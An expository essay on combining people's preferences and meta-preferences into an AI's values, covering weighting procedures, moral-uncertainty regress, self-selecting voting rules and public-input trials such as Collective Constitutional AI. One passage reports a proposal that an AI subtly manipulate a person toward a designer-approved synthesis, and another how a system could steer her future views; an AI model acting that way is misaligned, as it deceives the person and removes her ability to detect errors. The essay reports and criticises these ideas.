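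A commenter on the 2018 formalism suggested copying preferences onto several levels, so that the preferences on each level apply only to the level directly below, and then increasing the number of levels. For the hostile pair, both ideals have a weight of 10 on the top level, 0 on the next, 10 on the one after that, and so on. The weights at the bottom therefore depend on whether the number of levels is odd or even, so they approach no limit. For the friendly pair, the weights grow by 10 with every extra level. The commenter recognised that this is the same as repeating the original update, and thought a missing limit might be a useful sign of a contradiction. The system could use that sign to detect the problem, but would still need another way to choose the weights.

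Armstrong's own solution, from 2018, averages over every order in which the system could process the preferences. In each order, a preference starts with its original weight and is adjusted only by the preferences already processed. The hostile pair ends at (10, 0) in one order and (0, 10) in the other, which averages to (5, 5). The friendly pair ends at (10, 20) or (20, 10), which averages to (15, 15).

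The average always exists, and it treats the two ideals equally. But the friendly pair still gains 50% from mutual praise, and the gain grows quickly in larger groups. If ten preferences each have a weight of 10 and fully endorse all the others, the first stays at 10, the second rises to 20, the third to 40, and so on, doubling up to 5,120. The average weight is 1,023, about a hundred times the original. Armstrong's method therefore meets his first condition but can fail the second badly.

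Averaging over every ordering is also slow. Two preferences have two orderings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have more than two quintillion. Averaging over a random sample of orderings instead would make the calculation manageable but would not remove the boost.

### Weights that agree with each other

Another approach is to look for a fixed point, a set of weights that the update leaves unchanged. The hostile pair has one at (5, 5), because 10 - 5 = 5. The original process misses it by jumping from (10, 10) to (0, 0). If the system moved each weight only halfway towards its new value, both weights would go from 10 to 5 and stay there. However, (7, 3) and (10, 0) are also fixed points, so the result depends on the starting weights. Smaller steps don't help the friendly pair, since its weights still rise by 5 per round.

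Damping, which reduces the strength of every endorsement, solves both problems. Let bᵢ be the original weight of preference i, wᵢ its current weight, and e(j, i) the endorsement that preference j gives it. With a damping factor d between 0 and 1, each round replaces wᵢ with

max(0, bᵢ + d · Σ e(j, i) · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other preferences. With d = 1/2, the friendly pair goes through 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 and settles at 20 each, because 10 + 20/2 = 20. The hostile pair goes through 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25 and settles at about 6.7 each.

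| Procedure | Two opposed ideals | Two ideals that support each other |
|---|---|---|
| Update both at once, repeatedly | (10, 10) and (0, 0) for ever | No limit |
| Put one above the other | (10, 0) | (10, 20) |
| Average over both orders | (5, 5) | (15, 15) |
| Update both at once with damping of 1/2 | (6.7, 6.7) | (20, 20) |

Whether damping works depends on how much endorsement each preference receives. For each preference, add up the endorsements from all the others, ignoring minus signs, and let T be the largest of these totals. If

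d · T < 1,

the process converges to the same weights wherever it starts. The reason is that if we run the process from two different starting points, the largest difference between the two sets of weights shrinks by at least the factor d · T in every round. The floor at zero never widens a difference, so it doesn't interfere.

For either pair, T = 1 and damping of 1/2 is enough. For the ten preferences that all endorse each other, T = 9, and with damping of 1/2 the weights grow without limit. With d = 0.1 they settle, but at 100 each, so convergence doesn't satisfy Armstrong's second condition. A designer can still cap the boost, because no final weight can exceed the largest original weight divided by 1 - d · T. Choosing d so that d · T = 1/2, for example, limits the increase to a doubling. But d also determines how much effect a person's meta-preferences can have, and the designer can't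 derive its value from the preferences themselves.

Armstrong also mentioned a method by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it "eigenmorality". Aaronson started from a circular definition on which moral people are those who cooperate with other moral people. Google's original ranking of web pages had a similar circularity, since a page was important if important pages linked to it. In both cases, a computer can solve for all the scores at once. Applied to preferences, the method looks for weights that satisfy

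λ · wᵢ = Σ e(j, i) · wⱼ,

where λ is the same number for every preference. A list of weights with this property is an eigenvector of the table of endorsements. If no endorsement is negative and every preference is connected to every other through some chain of endorsements, exactly one list of shares has only positive entries.

Each ideal in the friendly pair gets half the weight. An eigenvector fixes only the proportions between weights, so no weight can grow without limit. But the calculation ignores the original weights, so the split would be equal even if one ideal had started at 30 and the other at 10. A love of bacon that no other preference endorses would get no weight. A group of preferences that endorsed only each other could dominate everything else, much as gang members who cooperated only among themselves could certify one another as moral.

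Opposed ideals also cause trouble. For the hostile pair, the equation with λ = 1 gives one ideal a positive weight and the other an equally large negative one, but swapping the signs gives an equally good solution. The solutions therefore show that the ideals conflict but don't determine which should get the positive weight. Google's ranking avoids the problem of unendorsed pages by giving every page a small baseline score. Adding such a baseline to preferences brings back the original weights and produces a version of the damped update.

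### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

A similar regress arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. She may also be unsure whether to follow the most probable theory or to average the theories' verdicts, weighted by probability. She then seems to need a third principle to choose between these two, and a fourth if she is unsure about the third. Some philosophers conclude that uncertainty at every level makes it pointless to look for such principles. Brian Weatherson avoids the regress by denying that there is a right way to respond to moral uncertainty.

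Andrew Sepielli suspected that each step up would permanently rule out at least one available action. If so, a decision-maker with finitely many actions would eventually have an answer. He didn't prove this, and it can fail. For example, if she gives equal credence at every level to a theory that ranks action A first and one that ranks action B first, neither action is ever ruled out.

Philip Trammell showed in 2019 that the levels converge under certain conditions. He assumes that there are finitely many actions and that their choiceworthiness is measured on a cardinal scale, so the sizes of differences matter and not just their order. He also places conditions on the theories at each level, but these are too weak to single out one theory as correct.

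A simple case shows how convergence can happen. Suppose someone is unsure between two moral theories, which value an action at 0 and 100. One principle for combining these values takes the midpoint, 50, and a more cautious one takes the point a quarter of the way up, 25. She is also unsure between the principles, so she applies both to their own results and gets 37.5 and about 31, then about 34 and 33. The values converge to 33⅓. The disagreement soon becomes too small to matter, even though she never finds out which principle is right.

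Stopping the process depends on each principle giving a value between those at the level below. If the values start at 0 and 100, and one principle always takes the lowest while the other takes the highest, they will still be 0 and 100 at every level. Stopping it also depends on a cardinal scale, because two opposite rankings have no midpoint. A regress of preferences is therefore easier to stop once the weights share a scale, but a person may also have conflicting views about which scale to use.

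Before Trammell's result, Christian Tarsney had objected to solutions of this kind on the grounds that fixed points need not exist and that people with limited minds can't be obliged to find the limit of an infinite series. In *Metanormative regress*, Tarsney (2024) accepts that stopping the regress takes at least one norm that applies to everyone regardless of their beliefs about norms, but argues that it doesn't have to be a first-order moral rule. He proposes, roughly, a requirement to do one's best to act rightly, given one's uncertainty about what is right. Someone who meets this requirement has a justified decision without appealing to higher-order norms.

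The objection about limited minds is weaker for a computer, which could get close to the limit in a few rounds if the values converged as fast as in the example. For cases where deliberation takes time and effort, the philosopher Hanti Lin proposed that a person may justifiably act once thinking further about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions. An AI system could use this rule, but it would have to estimate the value of further deliberation.

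### Voting on the voting rule

Groups face the same regress when they vote on how to vote. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins under the Borda rule, and A wins under Copeland's rule. If the annotators use the Borda rule to choose between these two rules, each will favour the rule that gives the response she prefers, so the Borda rule will select Copeland's rule over itself by 3 to 2.

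If the ballot also includes a rule that would pick C, the annotators' rankings of the three rules match their rankings of the three responses. The Borda rule now selects itself, with 7 points to Copeland's 6. Whether a rule selects itself can therefore depend on which losing rules are on the ballot.

In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proved that, among the voting rules he considered, dictatorships are the only ones that always select themselves when used to choose among rules. He considered rules that pick a single winner from any finite number of options, treat all options alike, and choose an option if every voter puts it first. He also assumed that voters judge rules only by their outcomes. "Always" here means for every set of voters' rankings and against every finite set of rival rules that also treat options alike. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator prefers the rule that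 gives her what she wants.

As with Arrow's theorem, the self-selection requirement is severe because it covers every possible case. A group can reasonably keep a voting rule that would lose to some contrived rival, and its members may value fairness as well as outcomes. Still, Koray's theorem rules out self-selection as a general test for identifying one acceptable democratic rule.

In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a more limited choice, in which a group decides how many votes it will require in a later vote on whether to keep or change something. They assumed that members' views are independent, that each member knows how likely she and the others are to favour a change, and that each wants the best chance of getting her way. They call a threshold self-stable if no alternative threshold can get enough votes, under the existing one, to replace it.

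Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Suppose three of five members each have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, a fourth has a 1/3 chance and a fifth a 1/5 chance. The threshold that gives each member the best chance of getting her way is 2 votes for the first three, 3 for the fourth and 4 for the fifth. The last two members can raise a threshold of 2 to 3, and the first three can then lower it back to 2. The group could go back and forth for ever, as the hostile ideals do. It would also vote to abandon a threshold of 1, 4 or 5.

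Barberà and Jackson's solution is a constitution with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the first. If it takes three votes to change the ordinary threshold, a threshold of 2 is stable in this group, because only two members want to raise it. Their model always allows a stable constitution, because if any change needs unanimous consent, a threshold that is some member's favourite is stable. But if this group required four votes for a change, both 2 and 3 would be stable, and the group would keep whichever it started with. The stability applies only to the ordinary threshold, because members don't vote on how many votes an amendment should need.

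### Preferences that refer to themselves or to the result

A preference can also apply to itself. For example, "simple preferences should count less" is itself a simple preference. Suppose it has an original weight of 10 and fully opposes every simple preference, including itself. Each round then replaces its weight w with 10 - w, so the weight alternates between 10 and 0. The opposite preference, "simple preferences should count more", would keep raising its own weight.

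The self-opposing preference has a fixed point at 5, where it counts for half its original weight. There is no fixed point if the system must either obey the preference completely or ignore it completely, because obeying it means ignoring it, and ignoring it removes the reason to ignore it.

Probabilistic self-reference, which Armstrong lists as a possible tool, removes some paradoxes in a similar way. One example is the sentence "This sentence has a probability below one half." If a reasoner knows she gives it a probability below one half, it is true and should have a probability of 1. If she knows she gives it a probability above one half, it is false and should have a probability of 0. That leaves only exactly one half. Paul Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that a reasoner can assign coherent probabilities to all such sentences at once, provided she knows her own probabilities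 only to within a margin of error, which can be as small as we like.

This suggests that a preference statement about its own weight need not make the whole synthesis inconsistent. But the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a practical way to calculate them. It also doesn't provide a way to choose between several consistent answers, of which the hostile pair had infinitely many, or show that the person would accept any of them.

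A more practical difficulty is the urge to reject whatever one is told one wants, which Armstrong thinks almost everyone has to some extent. The dieter may not mind the weight the system gives to bacon until she is told that this is what she really wants. If she always answers that the true figure is 5 higher, a system that keeps raising the weight in response will stop at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, only because the scale ends there.

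Armstrong suggested ignoring the objection if it would be equally strong whatever the result, since it would give no reason to choose one result over another. If some results or ways of presenting them provoke less resistance, the system could count this in their favour. He also passed on Tim Genewein's suggestion to involve the person in building the synthesis, perhaps by having her refine a first draft. This seems the best response, because she may object less to the result than to having it imposed on her.

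Armstrong went further and considered having the AI system subtly manipulate her towards a synthesis that its designers were confident was safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less and might rebel more. Her objection might also be correct, in which case manipulating her would remove one of the few signs that the synthesis had gone wrong.

Other preferences concern the finished utility function as a whole. Armstrong describes people who would much rather have pure total utilitarianism than a mixture that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. Raising the weight of total utilitarianism can't capture this preference, because they value the absence of everything else. In his 2019 agenda, a person can therefore give extra weight to simple preferences during the synthesis, but "the final result should be simple" can't act as an ordinary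 meta-preference.

A designer could handle some of these cases by comparing complete results instead of adjusting weights. Suppose a utility function that mixes several values scores 90 on someone's other preferences, and a pure one, containing only one value, scores 70, but she gives purity itself 30 points. The pure function then wins by 100 to 90. Comparing a finite list of candidates always ends, but in this example a single preference about the result removes every value but one from it.

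Wanting to agree with the result can be worse. In another of Armstrong's examples, the system predicts that a person will later give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so uses 5. Either way, her own weight will differ from the system's. If the system counts her wish to agree with it, it has a reason to steer her towards 5, which is the kind of influence on her future views that the rest of the method tries to prevent.

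### Arrow and Gödel

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also relies on self-reference. It shows that no suitable, consistent set of axioms for arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. The proof constructs a statement that in effect means "this statement cannot be proved." Kenneth Arrow noticed that the theorem resembled his own and asked whether anyone could make the resemblance precise.

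*Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025), later retitled *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, describes both theorems in the same terms. Gödel encoded statements as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about statements. Livson and Prokopenko treat a voting rule as an encoding too, because it turns a set of ballots into one collective ranking. They then ask whether anything within the system can detect, from the encoded forms alone, that two of the original items contradict each other.

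Any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator provably turns some pair of completely opposed sets of ballots into the same contradictory outcome, in which every option is ranked above every other. Because the outcome is the same for both sets, it cannot be used to tell them apart. In arithmetic, the corresponding test leads to a contradiction if the axioms are assumed to be both complete and suitably consistent.

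This establishes a shared mathematical form and gives a new cycle-based proof of Arrow's theorem. Livson and Prokopenko use "incomputability" to mean that certain information can't be recovered from the outcome alone. Voting is still computable in the everyday sense, because with finitely many voters and options, a computer can work through every set of ballots and find every majority cycle.

Fixed points also play opposite roles in the two theorems. In arithmetic, Gödel's self-referring statement is a fixed point, and it produces the incompleteness. In the voting system, a voter is a dictator exactly when merging the collective ranking into her ballot never changes the ballot. This fixed point helps to prevent the failure, and the contradictions become detectable if the collective ranking always copies her ballot exactly. The voters in Arrow's theorem also rank ordinary options and needn't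 have views about each other's preferences. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a synthesis involving meta-preferences must run for ever or contradict itself. The damped update is a counterexample because it handles preferences that refer to each other and always settles when d · T is below 1.

### Why stopping proves little

A process that stops may still have gone wrong. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* extends Armstrong's criticism of reflective equilibrium to many proposals for safe AI. In each, the process itself defines its stopping point, so a terrible morality would count as a valid endpoint if it were acceptable by its own standards.

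Errors make such an ending more likely. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. The task becomes much easier if she drops either value, and the dropped value is unlikely to return. Since the process stays at a stable point once it reaches one, a single mistake can end the search early.

The two opposed ideals show how this can happen. Suppose their original weights should both be 10, but the system measures one of them as 9. In each round, it subtracts half of each ideal's weight from the other's, then starts the next round from the results. The weights go from (10, 9) to (5.5, 4), (3.5, 1.25) and about (2.9, 0), where they stay, so a small error has permanently eliminated one ideal. If the system instead subtracts from the original weights in every round, as the damped update does, the weights settle at about (7.3, 5.3),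 which still reflects the error but keeps both ideals.

Besides keeping close to the starting point, Armstrong suggests reducing errors, specifying more of the values in advance, and working out what bad endings have in common. For example, designers could require the final values to be about as complex as current human values, which would reject a result that had become consistent by discarding most of them. In the comments on the post, one reader questioned whether values should reach an endpoint at all, since societies have always kept changing theirs. People could instead decide how they want their values to change. A system would then need to produce acceptable decisions along the way, even though the process would never finish.

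Designers who need a process to finish usually guarantee it by fixing a starting rule, which overrides some of the person's meta-preferences. Strict levels disregard her conviction that love for a particular person should limit the authority of abstract principles, if the principles are on a higher level. Averaging over orderings gives no extra weight to the order she thinks is right. Damping weakens every endorsement, including those she wants to count in full. Armstrong lets people's preferences modify his method, but he uses the unmodified method to decide how much those preferences count, even when people reject that method.

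He argues that designers should at least know when they are overriding someone in this way. They could also ask the dieter which rule she prefers. Her answer could change what the system serves for breakfast, because the hostile ideals end at (10, 0) with discipline on top but get equal weight under averaging. If her views about the rules also conflict, the designers will have to choose a rule for her.

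## Trials that turned many people's views into one result

Since 2016, several research teams have asked people for their views and combined the answers using a fixed rule. The first trials were about decisions over who should live, and later ones about how chatbots should behave.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others have blood type B and type A donors. The first patient can swap with only one of the others, so the remaining patient gets no kidney.

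Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break such ties. First, 100 people each named four patient features that should count and four that should not. The researchers kept the three features with the most support: age (80 mentions for, 10 against), health habits such as drinking (53 to 5) and illnesses unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Having dependents came fourth, at 18 to 5. The survey used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

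Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of eight fictional patients and chose one patient from each pair. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94% of comparisons. A 70-year-old who was otherwise the same won 56.1%, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 43.5%. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each type of patient, and the algorithm used the weights to choose between tied sets.

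In simulations, using the weights greatly changed the chances of a swap for patients whose blood types made one hard to find, but the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they put the patients. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say a real exchange would have to involve doctors, patients and policy-makers in setting the weights.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) object in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that such weights don't measure how much good a transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the method gives the young patient nine times the weight, but society need not value saving her nine times as much. How often people choose an option is a poor guide to how much it matters, and the same problem arises when developers train reward models. The error would matter if,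 for example, two sets of patients were tied, one with weights of 9 and 1 and the other with weights of 4 and 4. The first set would win by 10 to 8, although ranking the patients without weights doesn't favour either set.

### A model in place of the voters

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system to choose whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes have failed and it cannot avoid hitting someone. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge dilemmas of this kind. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The sample was self-selected, since it consisted of people who visited the site.

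A car can't poll voters during an accident, so the system learns their preferences in advance. It uses each person's choices to learn a model that scores outcomes by features such as the number, age and health of the victims, then combines these models into a single model of society. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law doesn't resolve.

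They prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system. The option with the highest typical score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and in which rising in people's rankings never hurts an option. The Borda rule, Copeland's rule and counting first choices all meet these conditions.

Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and the combined model avoids this problem only by leaving out the disagreements that cause it. In the version they use, the predicted share of voters who prefer one outcome to another depends only on the gap between the outcomes' typical scores, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. The combined model, like a reward model, therefore can't represent a majority cycle such as the one among the nine voters.

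Most of the aggregation therefore happens before any vote, when the system merges the individual models. The theorem holds for the merged model, but it is no evidence that the merging treated the original voters fairly.

### A constitution from public votes

In later trials, researchers asked people for general rules instead of choices between victims. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and the developers train on its judgements much as they would on human comparisons.

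*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which the public supplied the principles. The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. The experiment included only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because others had produced poor data in pilot runs.

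Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no way to do so.

To choose among the statements, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

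GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

where the product runs over the groups g. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the process requires much more than a majority. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.57, so it fails. The rule protects the smaller group from having the larger one's principles imposed on it.

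The protection depends on how the software groups people. Suppose one statement has 95% support in the first group and 78% in the second, and another has 80% and 92%. The first statement scores higher, 0.741 to 0.736. If the software split the second group into two groups with identical views, the scores would become 0.578 and 0.677, putting the second statement ahead even though nobody's opinion had changed. Near-copies of a group can therefore change the ranking here, just as near-copies of a response can change a reward model's ranking.

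### Statements on which the groups split

The researchers put 21 example statements on the ballot to get the voting started. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The two opinion groups disagreed about both, so neither entered the constitution.

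A consensus rule can keep a disputed principle out of the public's constitution, but the trained model will still respond to requests that raise the dispute, in a way no participant voted on. During a drought, for example, a user might ask the chatbot how to get round a limit on watering his garden. The model has to help, refuse or do something in between, and the constitution doesn't specify how much his freedom should count against his neighbours' water supply.

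Principles that everyone likes can also conflict. The final constitution had 75 principles, including that the AI should be as helpful and creative as possible and should scare people as little as possible. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants had agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary, but they hadn't voted on whether this should apply when someone wants a horror story.

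Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also gave all the principles equal weight and sensibly merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea wouldn't gain influence merely because several people had submitted it. But equal weighting means that avoiding scariness formally counts as much as avoiding harm, which participants may not have wanted.

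The median statement scored 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take the generally high agreement as a sign of common ground across political divides. But many statements were requests for qualities such as kindness, honesty and respect, which are easy to support until they conflict with something else. Huang and colleagues also note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

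### What the public's constitution changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.

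On political questions, the public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions than the other model's, in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles about impartiality. The way people want a chatbot to answer differs from the way they would answer themselves, so a model trained to reproduce the distribution of public opinion would not have been what these participants asked for.

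None of the tests measured how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The trial therefore shows that a public vote can produce a constitution and that training on it changes a model, but not that the model does what the voters decided, even where they agreed.

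### Asking which value is wiser

One of the winning principles was that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that searching for broad agreement favours vague statements like this one. They also oppose averaging people's values, because people live in different circumstances and learn over time, and an average would discard what the wisest have learned.

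Their alternative starts with an interview by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6th had used. Participants told GPT-4 what they would pay attention to in answering, and it generated a "values card" listing those things. For the girl's question, a card might include looking for ways to help her make her own choice, or for people with more life experience who could advise her.

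The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 cards. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows.

To find the best value for each situation, they used PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. If some participants think A is wiser than B, and others think C is wiser than A, then the votes for A over B also help C. Counting votes for each value separately would lose this information.

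Klingefjord and colleagues report that this helped people with relevant experience to influence the result. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This evidence covers only one value in one scenario. The people with experience also disagreed with each other, since their conversations contained 20 different values and only 22% produced "Informed Autonomy".

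### Why the graph had so few cycles

The arrows formed only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they calculated the result. About 4% of the time, they could find no value that balanced the two sides of a conflict, and they left those conflicts out too. They expect cycles where one side can gain only at the other's expense, and suggest handling these with separate models or a vote.

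Finding only one cycle is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs of values had no arrow between them, and a graph with few comparisons has few places for a cycle to appear. With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, although many belong to different situations. The cycle among the nine voters was visible only because every option was compared with every other.

The stories may also have made people agree. GPT-4 wrote each one to present the change of values as a gain in wisdom, and the researchers accept that a convincing story might sway participants. A second story, in which the person moves in the opposite direction, could test this. If most people called that change wiser too, the arrow would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

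The interviews removed some disagreement earlier still. Klingefjord and colleagues don't count political slogans or opinions about what others should do as values, so the interviewer looks for something more personal behind them. In one published transcript, a participant began by saying that abortion is murder. Her card ended up telling the chatbot to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that it would be wrong to encourage people to follow other religions. The interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the study was meant to combine such cards into a training target for a shared model. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer submitted it.

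Klingefjord and colleagues treat this conversation as a success because it uncovered a value behind an ideological statement. But the card leaves out the condition she kept repeating. Many people would welcome that, since the condition concerns what others believe, and there are good arguments for excluding some such preferences. But it disappeared during an interview that was supposed to record her view, so neither she nor anyone else could argue about whether to exclude it.

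### What participants' approval can establish

Klingefjord and colleagues judged their method largely by asking participants what they thought of it. About 89% felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. The researchers also ran two comparison studies on Polis, with 300 people each, and their method scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

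Approval matters because people are more likely to accept a system's rules if they trust the process behind them, but it is poor evidence that the process was fair. The survey could produce the same figure if 89% of participants belonged to a group that won every dispute and 11% to a group that lost them all. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to find out whether the dissatisfied participants had anything in common.

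Participants also approved of the graph before anyone had trained a model on it, so they couldn't know how a chatbot would apply their values in a conversation that went against their interests. The evidence that the values carry over to new situations is also ambiguous. Participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time), which Klingefjord and colleagues take to mean that the cards generalise well. The rates would also be similar if the cards were too general to distinguish a scenario about abortion from one about unfinished homework.

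Applying a different rule to the same input would better test how much the rule matters. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they varied the weights in their simulations. Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so others could sort people into a different number of groups, or let a simple majority decide, and see which principles change. The questions that split the two opinion groups are the hardest cases and need a separate test, in which people from both groups judge how the finished model handles them.

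### Priorities that participants didn't set

In each trial, the designers settled some of the most important questions before anyone took part, though their choices are easy to defend. The kidney algorithm always maximises the number of transplants and uses public preferences only to break ties. If it can save either three patients or two, it saves the three, even if participants would have given the two a higher combined weight. The self-driving car looks for technical and legal answers before it uses its model of society.

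The Anthropic constitution that served as a baseline for the public's version had 58 principles, which a small group of developers had chosen from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The developers dealt with some conflicts by writing exceptions into the principles. For example, the model was to avoid giving medical advice but could discuss general questions about medicine. Under one principle, responses were to be "above all" wise, peaceful and ethical. But the full list had no order of priority, so when two principles conflicted, the model again had to decide how to balance them.

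Edelman and colleagues make a broader criticism of rules of this kind, including the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They argue that plain text doesn't separate values from slogans and other signals, and gives a model no reliable way to reason from one case to the next. As a result, developers have to keep patching the rules when a vague principle fails in a new situation. Their example is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Deciding whether a rule against slurs should apply there requires knowing what the rule is for.

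Ranking the principles would settle more of these conflicts than treating them as equal. But a developer's ranking would also replace aggregation wherever it applied. Once the developer has put safety above helpfulness, for example, users' views about the balance no longer affect the result. A public process could instead ask people to rank the principles or judge cases in which they conflict. Huang and colleagues suggest having participants judge particular cases. People would probably agree less on these questions than they did on kindness and honesty.

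Written rules have one advantage over a reward model, whoever writes them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can read a constitution and debate its values more easily than it can examine the choices of paid annotators. For example, someone who thinks the chatbot should write horror stories can find the principle about scariness and argue against it.
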